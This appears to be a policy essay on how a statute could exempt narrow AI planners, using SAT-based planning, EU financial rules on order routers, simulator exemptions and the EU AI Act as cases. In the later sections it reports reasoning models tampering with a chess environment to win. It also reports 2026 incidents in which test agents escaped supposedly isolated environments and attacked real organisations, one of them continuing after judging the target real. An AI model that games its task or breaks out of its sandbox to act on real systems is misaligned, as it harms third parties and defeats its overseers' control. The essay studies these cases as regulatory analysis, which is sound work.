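Chess passes the test on every reading of it. Chess programs write a move as a starting square, a destination square and, for a pawn promotion, the new piece. Counting from every square of an empty board, a queen has 1,456 moves and a knight has 336, and together these cover every pair of squares that any other piece can move between. Pawn promotions add 176, which brings the full list to 1,968 moves. The rules of chess determine what each move does to a position. Promoting a pawn to a queen gives a player moves that were illegal a moment earlier, but all of them were already on the list.

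Most everyday planners pass the test less clearly. A route planner's actions are the roads on its map, which change whenever the map does. A delivery optimiser gets new stops every morning. Neither could pass if "fixed in advance" meant fixed on the day the developer sold the program, so a workable rule would have to let people change the list of actions between runs and forbid only changes made by the planner itself. Segler and colleagues' synthesis planner does better here, because its reaction rules stay the same from one molecule to the next, but it does worse on whether actions have fixed meanings, since the same reaction can turn out differently under different conditions. Software that searches for new molecules also has a closed action space, whether it is looking for medicines or poisons.

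### How a SAT solver plans deliveries

SAT solvers are the hardest case for the fixed-list reading. A solver can only set each variable to true or false, so its list of actions is short and never changes, but people can use it to plan almost anything.

Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed this use in *Planning as Satisfiability* (1992). As Rintanen explains in *Planning and SAT* (2021), the method turns a planning problem and a chosen number of steps into a formula that has a solution exactly when some plan of that length reaches the goal. A program can then read the plan off the solution.

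Suppose a truck serves Leeds, York and Hull. It starts in Leeds, where package 1 is waiting to go to Hull. Package 2 is already on the truck and has to go to York. The situation at any moment consists of 11 facts, each true or false:

- the truck is in a given city (3 facts);
- a given package is in a given city (6 facts);
- a given package is on the truck (2 facts).

There are 18 actions. The truck can drive from any city to either of the others (6), and the driver can load either package in any city (6) or unload it there (6).

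A plan with five steps has six moments, one before the first step and one after each step. The formula needs a variable for every action at every step and for every fact at every moment:

18 × 5 + 11 × 6 = 90 + 66 = 156.

The clauses then have to rule out every combination of values that doesn't describe a working plan. Kautz, McAllester and Selman, in *Encoding Plans in Propositional Logic*, compare several ways of writing them. One of these gives the following clauses for the truck:

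| What the clauses require | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The right starting situation | The truck is in Leeds at moment 0 | 11 |
| The goal | Package 1 is in Hull at moment 5 | 2 |
| Every action has its conditions and effects | If the truck drives from Leeds to York in step 2, it is in York at moment 2 | 330 |
| Nothing changes without a cause | If package 1 is on the truck at moment 1 but not at moment 0, the driver loaded it in step 1 | 110 |
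| At most one action per step | The driver does not load package 1 in Leeds and package 2 in York in the same step | 765 |

That makes 1,218 clauses. The original version of this encoding also had a dummy action for steps in which nothing happens, but Kautz and colleagues point out that "nothing changes without a cause" clauses make it unnecessary.

Choosing one of eighteen actions at each of five steps gives about 1.9 million possible sequences, and only two of them work. In one, the driver loads package 1, drives to York, unloads package 2, drives to Hull and unloads package 1. The other visits Hull first. For either plan, the solver sets 23 variables to true and 133 to false. Five of the true variables stand for actions, and listing them in step order gives the plan. A planner of this kind can start with one step and add another each time the solver proves that no solution exists. With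 four steps, the truck's formula has 127 variables and no solution, so five steps is the minimum.

Real problems are much bigger, and in the 1990s they were often too big to solve. Kautz and colleagues reported that their systematic solver solved planning formulas with about 2,000 variables in a few seconds but needed six hours at 2,800. *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability* (Kautz, 2006) compared six solvers on an airport traffic planning problem with 249,738 variables and 13.8 million clauses. The two oldest, from 1997, crashed or failed to finish within 24 hours. One from 2001 took 14 minutes, and MiniSat, a free solver from 2003, took 28 seconds on the same processor.

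Those solvers were general-purpose programs. *Unifying SAT-based and Graph-based Planning*, by Kautz and Selman, describes Blackbox, a planner that writes a formula, passes it to any of several solvers and converts the answer back into a plan. Kautz's planner Satplan won the track for optimal plans at the 2004 international planning competition without any new type of encoding. He credits the win to faster solvers and a harder set of problems. People working on an exempt component can therefore make every planner that uses it more capable without writing any planning software.

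The method's formula grows with the length of the plan, and in the worst case it can become exponentially larger than the original problem. Rintanen considers this tolerable in practice because most planning problems of interest have reasonably short plans.

### Relabelling the variables

In the truck example, the solver reads a file that numbers the variables from 1 to 156 and gives each clause as a short row of numbers, with a minus sign for "not". The file contains none of the example's words. The program that wrote the encoding keeps a separate key, which might record that variable 7 means loading package 1 in Leeds in the first step.

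Someone could replace the key without changing the formula. The three cities could become three computers, the truck an intruder's login session, and the packages two files. Driving would then mean moving the session between computers, and loading and unloading would mean picking up a file and leaving it somewhere. The same 1,218 clauses would describe a plan for moving a stolen file to a computer the intruder controls, and the solver would return the same 23 true variables. An inspector examining the solver before and after the change would find the same program with the same two actions.

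A fixed-list test applied to the solver alone therefore exempts any planning problem that someone can encode. Applied to the general optimisers used for many schedules and delivery rounds, the test has the same flaw, because researchers followed Kautz and Selman with translations of planning into integer programming and other kinds of constraint problem, as Rintanen notes. Chess engines are much harder to misuse in this way because the rules of chess are part of the program and few problems outside chess have the same structure.

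A fair objection is that the solver contributes little of what makes a plan dangerous. Before it could find the intruder's plan, someone had to know which computers there were, what the session could do on each and what the effects would be. Nobody can write out by hand all the actions open to a program on the internet and their effects. But language models can now write encodings too, and an exemption for solvers would apply wherever the encoding came from. Someone who wanted to build a restricted planner would therefore have a reason to build it around a solver and argue that the part doing the searching was exempt.

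### Testing the solver together with its encoding

The obvious fix is to test the solver and the encoding as one system. The developer of the delivery planner would give an inspector the key to the encoding and the program that acts on the solver's answers. The inspector could then confirm that the 18 actions concern a truck and two packages, that each action always has the same effect, and that none of them creates a new action.

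This repair creates a problem for people who make general solvers. They supply the same program to everyone and never see the formulas users give it, so they can't know whether a particular use would pass the test. The developers of a free solver such as MiniSat may not know who the users are. If the law restricted solvers that come without an encoding, developers would need a licence for a program that only satisfies clauses. If it exempted them, whoever combines a solver with an encoding would have to be responsible for passing the test.

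Those users seldom write their formulas by hand. A scheduling program might generate a new one every time an order arrives. No inspector could read them all, so the inspector would have to approve the program that writes them. This is feasible for a program that can express only trucks, packages and cities, but not for Blackbox, which accepts any problem in STRIPS, a standard notation that lists what each action requires, adds and deletes. General planners like Blackbox would fail the test even if people gave them only harmless problems.

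Users can also relabel a program's inputs. A user of the approved delivery program could enter the names of three computers in place of cities, and the program would still plan the intrusion. To establish what the actions mean, an inspector has to trace the output to the person or machine that carries it out. A driver will ignore an instruction to go from one server to another, but a program written for the purpose may execute it.

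Kautz says that planning problems have a regular structure that sets them apart from other searches. Each fact appears as a row of variables, one for every moment, and the same pattern of clauses links actions to their conditions and effects at every step. An inspector without the key might detect this structure with an automatic scan, but the scan would also flag as planning much of the work of engineers who check whether a chip or a program could ever reach a faulty state. These engineers adopted a similar encoding soon after planning with SAT solvers became widely known, and their formulas also describe a system at successive moments.

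A developer who wanted to avoid the scan could alter the formula. Kautz and colleagues show how to remove either the variables for actions or those for facts without losing the plan. Without its action variables, the truck's formula has 66 variables, all for facts, and the plan is still easy to recover. If package 1 is in Leeds at one moment and on the truck at the next, the driver must have loaded it. Removing the actions can make the formula grow exponentially in the worst case, but removing the facts makes it grow much less. The most basic translation in Rintanen's chapter has no action variables to begin with.

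To test for growth, an inspector also has to decide how long to watch the planner. A SAT-based planner can't gain an action within a single run, because the encoding program has to write out the whole formula before the solver starts. Kautz calls this the most fundamental limitation of the approach, but it makes the inspector's job easier.

Between runs the picture changes. Suppose the delivery company adds an action for hiring a second truck, and its computer places the order automatically. Tomorrow's encoding will describe two trucks:

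| | One truck | Two trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 11 | 16 |
| Actions | 18 | 36 |
| Variables in a five-step formula | 156 | 276 |

Each day's list looks closed on its own, so an inspector would have to compare the two to see that an action on the first day's list had added 18 actions to the second day's. The company could avoid this objection by listing the second truck from the start and marking it as unavailable, which would lengthen the list without changing the planner's behaviour. Hiring a truck is harmless, but the same arrangement would look less so if the action rented computing time or opened an account on a trading platform.

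### Actions that are too broad

A developer can also keep the list short by making one action very broad. For example, a planner's list might consist of "read a file", "write a file" and "run this script", where a script is a text of computer commands. This list has only three entries and never changes, but a script of 100 ordinary keyboard characters can take about 10¹⁹⁸ forms, and some of them will do things the developer never considered.

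Planning researchers have terms that help with part of this problem. Kautz and colleagues distinguish an operator, such as "move x from y to z", from an action, which is an operator with its blanks filled in. If a statute counted actions rather than operators, "drive from one city to another" would count as six and "run this script" as 10¹⁹⁸. A ceiling on the count would catch the script, but also some harmless software, such as a large route planner with millions of roads.

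A better criterion is whether the developer can state all of an action's effects. Under Rintanen's definition, an action consists of a precondition, which must hold before the planner can use the action, and a set of effects, which are the facts that become true or false afterwards. "Load package 1 in Leeds" fits this form easily. For "run this script", a developer could list "the script has run" as the only effect. That entry would be formally correct, so a solver would accept it and plan with it, but it would omit whatever the script changes. An inspector would therefore have to check whether the stated effects are complete. There is no general way to do this for arbitrary scripts, because no procedure can work out from the text of every program what it will eventually do. Computer scientists have known this since the 1930s.

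The action "run this script" fails the fixed-meanings reading because its effect depends on the script. It also fails the no-growth reading, since a script can install another program and so give the planner new commands. A developer with a legitimate need to run scripts could replace the general action with, say, twenty particular scripts that people have read. Each would be an ordinary action whose effects someone can write down.

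Breadth is a matter of degree, however, and some of the exempt software has broad actions. A superoptimiser searches among the processor's instructions. Most of these do small things like adding two numbers, but processors commonly have an instruction that passes a request to the operating system, which may then open a file or send a message. An inspector would want to know whether the search could include that instruction, since a superoptimiser restricted to arithmetic doesn't need it.

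### Actions missing from the list

A developer's list of possible actions can also be wrong about what the system can do. Suppose a language model plays chess through a connection that gives it general access to a computer. The developer may describe its action space as the 1,968 chess moves, because the task calls for only those. But the connection will accept many other commands, and the instruction to play chess doesn't block them.

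Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) to win at chess, and found that some altered the game environment. Scher and colleagues cite this work as evidence that current models exploit unintended solutions despite their developers' efforts. A legislator would expect a chess-playing system to have a closed action space. The chess engine Stockfish does have one, because its search can build a plan only from moves that its code generates, and an inspector can find and read that code. A language model has no equivalent component, so a list of its permitted moves describes what the developer wants but does not show what else the model can do.

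For chess, the developer can easily fix this by putting a small program between the model and the game to discard any output that isn't one of the 1,968 moves. An inspector would then need to examine only that program, not the model. This approach requires a complete list of acceptable outputs, which doesn't exist for an agent used to write software or answer email.

The meaning of a listed action can also change by accident. The FinanceFeeds article *MiFID II contains Europe's very draconian approach toward algo trading* describes how this nearly destroyed Knight Capital, an American securities firm, in August 2012. The firm's automated system for routing share orders ran on eight servers. Its programmers assigned a new function to a flag, a marker that switches a function on, which had previously activated an obsolete test function called Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new software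 to one of the servers, so the flag still activated Power Peg there. A fixed-list inspection would have found the same flag on all eight servers and missed the difference.

### Order routers in EU financial law

European financial law has contained an exemption for software that makes a narrow set of decisions since 2014. The second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires firms that engage in algorithmic trading to test and control their software. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm, with little or no human intervention, automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as whether to place it, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes any system used only to route orders to trading venues, such as stock exchanges. *Algorithmic trading*, an entry in the handbook of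 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, keeps the same exclusion.

A router that only chooses a venue has a closed action space in the fixed-list sense, because its actions are the venues. "Smart" order routers can also determine other parameters of an order. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), a router that does so falls within the definition of algorithmic trading. An automated order router stays outside the definition, even if it uses algorithms, as long as it determines only the venue or venues and changes nothing else about the order.

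The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, has had to return to this boundary several times. A list of questions and answers from ESMA (2022) has entries on automated order routers from December 2016 and on identifying algorithmic trading from April 2017. In ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), the question was whether software that manages an order as well as routing it counts, and ESMA answered that it does. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) added longer lists of examples. Applied to an order for 10,000 shares, the guidance works out as follows:

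| What the software does | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|
| Sends the whole order, unchanged, to one of several exchanges | No |
| Divides it into ten orders of 1,000 before sending it | Yes |
| Sends the part that one exchange leaves unfilled to another | Yes |
| Adjusts the price as the market moves | Yes |
| Sets the quantity, then waits for a trader to approve the order | Yes |
| Alerts a trader, who decides on the order and places it by hand | No |

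A supervisor can check the exclusion without understanding how the router chooses a venue, by comparing the order it receives with the order it sends out. If anything besides the venue differs, the software has made a decision outside the permitted set. The same method would work for other planners with well-defined inputs and outputs. For example, an inspector could check that a delivery optimiser changes only the sequence of stops and leaves the addresses and packages unchanged.

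ESMA says a trader's sign-off does not take a firm outside the definition of algorithmic trading, because the algorithm has still determined the parameters. *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* (2020), Better Regulation's copy of the British version of the rule, similarly counts a system as having no or limited human intervention if it makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order.

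The boundary is still unclear after a decade of guidance. The 2016 regulation allows an exempt router to choose a "venue or venues", but ESMA's 2022 answer requires the order to keep its size. It is hard to see how a router could spread one order over several exchanges without dividing it. The 2026 briefing also treats choosing a venue by cost, speed or quality of execution as determining a trading parameter when it goes "beyond simple routing". Cost and speed are the usual reasons for preferring one exchange to another, so a firm whose router uses them could reasonably conclude that it is exempt under the regulation but not under the briefing, which isn't binding.

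ESMA has also run into the problem of firms choosing their own units, because the rules require them to test each trading strategy but do not define a strategy. According to ESMA, some firms may lump many instruments and venues together as a single strategy, while others may claim to have thousands. A developer listing a planner's actions would have the same freedom and, in the extreme case, could list "run this script" as a single action, whatever the script does. ESMA responded by defining a strategy by its trading objective and insisting that it produce behaviour a supervisor can observe.

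An exemption for planners could borrow the retesting rule described in the briefing. Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, which ESMA takes to include using it for new instruments or venues, changing how it sets prices and retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that small adjustments may add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Under a similar rule, adding a road to a planner's map would not require an inspection, but giving the planner an action for hiring trucks would.

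Solver developers would benefit from ESMA's treatment of bought-in software. A firm that trades with someone else's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules, and it must understand and control the software well enough to show that it complies. The same rule for planning software would put the duty on the company that combines a solver with an encoding. The solver's developers would still bear some of the burden, because customers would ask them for documentation and access that free projects in particular may not have the staff to provide.

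The Commission's regulation also covers arrangements designed to escape a definition. High-frequency trading, a fast kind of algorithmic trading, has a threshold based on the number of messages a firm sends. Normally only messages for trading on the firm's own account count, but others count too if the arrangement as a whole, in all its circumstances, is structured to avoid being classed as own-account trading, for example by passing orders between companies in the same group. A planning statute could treat relabelled encodings the same way, but supervisors would then have to prove the purpose of an arrangement, which takes longer than comparing two orders.

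There are reasons to expect less from such an exemption in AI law. A firm whose router falls outside the MiFID II exclusion can keep using it, but has to test it, control it and keep records. A developer facing a ban would have much more to gain from stretching the definition. Even in finance, the evidence is limited, because ESMA describes the under-reporting of algorithms as a risk but gives no figure for how often it happens.

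The bigger difference is that the directive could name the decisions that matter in a single sentence, because everyone in a market agrees on what an order's price, quantity and venue are. No comparable list exists for planners in general. A legislature that copied the method would need separate lists of permitted decisions for delivery vans, factory machines and chemical reactions, and a general solver would have no list.

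## Testing for operation only inside a simulator

A planner passes the second test if it operates only inside a simulator. The argument for this exemption is that a plan that fails in a simulator harms nobody. Airlines let trainee pilots crash simulated aircraft, and a legislature might likewise let people run any search whose actions take effect only in a program.

The test is hard to apply because "operates" could refer only to the planner's search or also to the use of its result. A route planner compares routes by adding up travel times on a map, without moving any vehicle. The map is a simple simulator, since it determines where each road leads and how long the drive takes. Almost every planner searches this way, so almost every planner passes if an inspector examines only the search. If the inspector also examines how the result is used, a route planner fails once a driver follows its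 route, and nearly every other commercially useful planner fails too.

| Planner | What the search acts on | Where the result goes | Passes on its search? | Passes on its result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine playing itself | Rules of chess | Stays in the program | Yes | Yes |
| Route planner | Map with travel times | Driver | Yes | No |
| Software that designs molecules | Programs that predict properties | Chemist | Yes | No |
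| Superoptimiser | The computer's own processor | Programmer or compiler | Doubtful | No |
| SAT-based planner for stealing a file | Encoding of a computer network | Intruder | Yes | No |

An inspector who looked only at the search would get the last two rows backwards. The file-stealing planner, which uses the relabelled truck formula, would pass because it only sets variables to true or false. The harmless superoptimiser might fail because it runs its candidate programs on a real processor. Looking at the result would catch the file-stealing planner, but the exemption would then cover little besides self-playing chess engines, computer opponents in video games and research competition entries.

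### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski drew a distinction that explains why the two readings give such different results. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs one. Trying a bad option wastes only the time it takes to evaluate and doesn't change how good the remaining options are. A control process gets only one path through the world. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its course and can't go back to try another.

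The van from the earlier examples shows the difference between control and selection. Without a map, a driver could find the fastest route by taking the bridge on Monday (13 minutes), the road past the station on Tuesday (11) and the ring road on Wednesday (14). This is control, because each trial is also a real delivery to a waiting customer. With a map, a program can use selection instead, comparing the three routes instantly so that the driver takes only the fastest.

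Many systems are both selectors and controllers. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well and can't take a move back, but it chooses each move by searching through thousands or millions of possible moves. Demski writes that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. People can judge such a system as a selector, by whether it finds options that score well in its model, or as a controller, by whether it achieves its goals in the real environment. Demski compares the difference between these two standards to the difference between a map and the territory it represents.

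Restrictions on AI planning exist because people fear what a system would do in the world, not what it would compute. An inspector therefore needs to look at the planner's result and check whether the planner forms part of a controller. Looking only at the search would show whether selection happens in a model, which is true of almost any planner.

However, Demski's distinction is too loose to put into a statute. He gives examples but no definition, suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of system, and ends by saying that he is probably still confused about the issue. A developer and a regulator could both apply his terms correctly to the same chess program and reach opposite conclusions.

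Even the lenient reading would exclude a few systems that search in the physical world, such as a robot that learns to walk by trial and error in a real room, or an automated laboratory that makes and tests one molecule after another. If developers moved such work into simulators to qualify for the exemption, some of it would probably become safer, but they could still use the results outside them.

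### From the simulator to the machine

Engineers often design a controller by searching in a model. The process is particularly clear in an example from fusion research. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, away from its walls. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, produced a controller for TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, in three steps:

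1. A researcher wrote an objective function that scored the plasma's position, current and shape at each moment and penalised states the team wanted to avoid.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm tried out voltages in a simulator of the tokamak and gradually improved a neural network that chose them.
3. The team compiled the finished network into a small program and ran it on the real machine without any further training.

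In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed over to the network, which set the voltages of all 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. In a first set of manoeuvres lasting about a second, the network's typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma's current and 0.75 centimetres in its shape. The team considered errors of up to 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres reasonable. A network trained the same way later held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds.

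Neither the training program nor the network would need a licence under a restriction with a lenient simulator exemption. The training program is a planner because it searches for a network that scores well, but it searches only inside the simulator. The finished network operates outside the simulator, but it arguably isn't a planner, because it turns measurements into voltages in four layers of arithmetic without comparing alternative plans. A developer could follow the same steps to avoid needing a licence for a system the legislature meant to restrict, even though the search would still determine what happened in the real world.

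The transfer worked because Degrave and colleagues modelled the delays, measurement noise and voltage errors of the real equipment. They also varied the properties of the simulated plasma during training, so that the network would cope with conditions nobody could predict exactly, and penalised it for entering states in which they knew the simulator was inaccurate. An inspector could treat such details as a sign that a developer intends to use the result on real equipment. These details wouldn't prove that intention, because an engineer studying how noise affects a tokamak would build the same simulator.

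Other teams have continued this work. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied the technique to a plasma instability. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used machine learning on TCV both to model how the plasma behaves and to plan how to ramp it down.

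Success with tokamaks doesn't imply that any plan made in a simulator would work in the world. Physicists can write down equations for a plasma, and the team could measure exactly where the real plasma went wrong. Nobody has a comparably accurate simulator of a national economy or of how a company's staff would respond to an intruder. Using a simulator's plans in the world therefore works best for narrow-domain planners, which are mostly the ones that a legislature wants to exempt. A general planner that relied on a poor simulator would produce plans that often failed, but an inspector couldn't count on those failures.

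A legislature could close the gap by ending the exemption once anyone uses any kind of result outside the simulator. The tokamak network would then need a licence, but so would every route that a driver follows.

### Distilling a search into a network

The tokamak network learned from its own attempts in the simulator. A developer can also train a network to imitate an existing planner's answers and then discard the planner. This technique is called distillation.

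Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested the limits of this in chess. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. Computing them one at a time would have taken 8,864 days (about 24 years), but a thousand processors in parallel could do it in nine days.

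The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the scores. The largest had 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. To choose a move, the program feeds each legal move into the network and plays the one with the highest predicted score. It never examines the opponent's replies, although comparing thirty or so moves might still count as a search under a strict legal reading.

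The table compares this network with Stockfish and two programs that learned by playing against themselves, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs, and the last column gives results on 10,000 chess puzzles.

| Program | Looks ahead when it plays? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
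| Leela, scoring network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, the engine it imitates | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The distilled network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, against people playing fast games on Lichess. Memory can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. But its rating against other programs on the same site was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would keep playing, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that the network's occasional tactical mistakes do it more harm against programs. Stockfish would score about 91% against the network, based on the gap between their tournament ratings.

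The network also had trouble finishing games. When several moves were almost certain to win, it could switch between winning plans without completing any. The researchers therefore had Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the program that played on Lichess still used a little search.

A developer could use distillation to get around the simulator test by running a capable planner in a sealed laboratory, recording its answers and selling a network trained on them. An inspector who examined the product would find no planner. Stockfish and GCC are partial examples of this approach. Stockfish's scoring network learned from Leela's scores, and GCC includes a table of a superoptimiser's discoveries.

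It may also be hard to establish that a network has stopped searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) presents a position in which the team's network shows long-term planning, and refers to research on lookahead inside one of the team's older networks. If a network can learn to look ahead within its own layers, the absence of search code in a product does little to show that the product doesn't search.

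Ruoss and colleagues expect a network trained by distillation to be unlikely to do much better than the program it imitates, and theirs did noticeably worse. A network distilled from a harmless route planner would therefore be about as harmless as the planner. The loophole matters if a legislature exempts a dangerous planner just because it runs only in a simulator, since a network distilled from that planner can be used outside the simulator.

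### A simulator that follows the world

A developer can also feed live data into a simulator. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) describes several hypothetical ways of getting around the research exemption in the EU's AI law. In one, a developer claims to be testing a system in a fully controlled simulation but regularly adds small amounts of live data, so that the simulation reproduces real conditions.

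A delivery company could do this quite openly. Its planner would always search in a simulator of the company's vans, but what the company could do with the results would depend on the age of the data:

| Data in the simulator | What the company could use the planner for |
|---|---|
| Last year's deliveries | Deciding where to build a depot |
| Tonight's orders | Preparing tomorrow's rounds |
| Van positions from a minute ago | Directing the vans as they drive |

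If the simulator uses data from a minute ago, it includes the effects of the planner's earlier plans. When a van follows its new route into a traffic jam, the delay appears in the simulator and the planner reroutes the van. The planner is then using feedback to correct its plans, much as the missile corrects its course, although each search still takes place entirely within a program. ORION's morning recalculations at UPS come fairly close to this.

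A legislature could easily write a rule about the age of the data, for example by exempting only simulators whose data is at least a month old. A company couldn't direct its vans with such a simulator, but a researcher could still compare planning methods in it. An inspector would need a complete log of incoming data, since a developer who added live data only now and then could stop before a visit. The rule would have no effect on planners that don't need fresh data. The tokamak network learned everything in advance, and a plan for breaking into a target's computer network might work for as long as that network stayed the same.

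Meszaros and colleagues also describe a system that collects live data without acting on it. A device in a hospital room might record conversations between doctors and patients and send them to a laboratory, where the developer tests the system's predictions without sending any output back to the hospital. They conclude that whether this counts as testing in the real world depends on the system's intended purpose. If the purpose is diagnosis, testing its diagnoses on real patients may count even though no doctor sees them, while only checking that the device's microphone works may not.

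Dividing a system into parts makes the boundary even harder to check. In another example from Meszaros and colleagues, a company splits a diagnostic program into three models. It declares the image-preparation model for real-world testing and keeps the other two in the laboratory, where they benefit from real data without being declared. They stress that their examples are hypothetical and that such strategies would be unlikely to succeed under EU law, because it applies to any system that affects people in the Union. A planning company could similarly declare its data collection and describe the planner behind it as a laboratory simulation. A planning statute that exempted simulators without a similar rule about effects would be easier to evade.

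### Verifying that a simulator is isolated

The simulator test also works only if an inspector can confirm that the simulator has no connection to the outside world. Four AI companies had trouble confirming this for their own tests in 2026.

In the first case to become public, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

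The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which the company published on 30 July, reports that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations. In one incident, a program that a model had released to the public ran on 15 real systems. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

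Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that this happened during tests run by Irregular, the security firm that had also partnered with Anthropic. Meta has also disclosed a case linked to Irregular's tests, which it said involved neither an escape from a secure environment nor an advanced attack. An Irregular spokesperson said the firm had told all the affected companies in late July and had fixed every known problem on its side.

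These systems were all general language-model agents, and at least in Anthropic's tests they had instructions to break into computers. A chess engine or route planner with the same open connection would only have output a move or a route. The incidents are therefore evidence about how well organisations verify isolation, but they provide no evidence that narrow-domain planners are dangerous.

Anthropic's account is the most useful of these for an inspector because it explains how the error went unnoticed. The instructions for each test described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines did have access, and neither company knew. An inspector who relied on the documents would have read that the environment was sealed. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic found all three only on 24 July,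 a day after starting its review. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

Spot checks of the system's behaviour would probably have missed the problem too. It was visible in only six of 141,006 runs, so an inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Checking the connection directly would have worked much better, because the path was open whether or not a model used it. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

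The models' conclusions about whether they were in a simulator were unreliable. One recognised that it had probably reached a real system but continued its attack. Another considered that possibility but again concluded that everything was simulated. A third concluded that its target was real and stopped. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Cohen worried that an agent would recognise that an opportunity to escape was fake, but in Anthropic's tests models made the opposite error and treated real computers as fake.

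Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, and contrasts them with OpenAI's case, in which the models exploited an unknown flaw to get out. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and it was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published its account. The two explanations call for different checks by an inspector. A competent technician can find an open connection but can't check for a flaw that is still unknown, so to guard against such flaws the inspector would need a stronger barrier, such as a machine with no network hardware.

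Isolation is easier to verify for a narrow-domain planner than for a general agent, and it matters less. An inspector can read a chess engine's code and confirm that it only takes in positions and prints moves. That closed action space makes the engine safe to run on a computer with an internet connection, so the simulator test adds almost nothing. The test would matter most for general agents, whose isolation even their developers have failed to verify. Even if a simulator is perfectly sealed, a person can still read the plan and carry it out.

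### Research and real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The closest existing law to a simulator exemption is the research exclusion in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing or development on an AI system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, but it adds that "[t]esting in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion."

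Placing a system on the market means offering it to others in the Union for the first time, whether or not they pay. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, including use by the company that built it. If a European chemical company copied the tokamak method to control a plant, and the controller counted as an AI system, the Act would apply as follows:

| Stage | Covered by the Act? |
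|---|---|
| Training the controller in a simulator | No |
| Trying it out on a working plant | Yes, as testing in real-world conditions |
| Selling it, or using it in the company's own plant | Yes |

The EU AI Act handles the use of results outside the simulator better than a plain simulator exemption would. Its preamble explains that a company still has its duties under the Act when a system that results from exempt research reaches the market or enters service, so a controller isn't exempt then just because it learned in an exempt simulator. The Act also covers some developers outside the EU if people use their system's output within the EU.

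Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the Act can apply even if a company never releases its system. The law is not settled, but on Apollo's reading it may be enough that the company uses the system internally, or that it makes the output of a system abroad available to staff in the EU. If courts agreed, a company that kept a planner in its laboratory but acted on the plans would lose the exclusion.

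The boundary is weak because, as Meszaros and colleagues point out, the Act sets out how companies must conduct tests in real-world conditions but does not define "real-world conditions". Readers have to infer the meaning from the surrounding rules. A test in a working hospital clearly counts and one in a sealed simulator clearly does not, but it is unclear how the Act would classify a simulator with a live data feed, or a test like Anthropic's, which the company designed as a simulation but which accidentally reached real organisations.

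Paragraph 6 separately excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This exclusion is hard to apply when a system's purpose changes. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a university that buys a company's cancer-detection system and uses it only for research. The exclusion does not cover this, because the company developed the system for patients. They find the law unclear when developers start building a medical system but finish it as a research tool. A planning statute that exempted software "intended only for simulation" would raise the same questions.

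The EU AI Act lets providers of certain high-risk systems test them outside the laboratory, in real-world conditions, if they register the test and meet other requirements. A test may last six months, with an extension of up to six more if the provider notifies the authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to more kinds of high-risk system, and the Act's new *Article 60a* lets member states allow tests of others under their own frameworks. The legislators met the demand for realistic testing by permitting more of it under supervision, and they left the wording of the research exclusion unchanged. A planning statute could do the same by combining a narrow simulator exemption with a licence for supervised trials.

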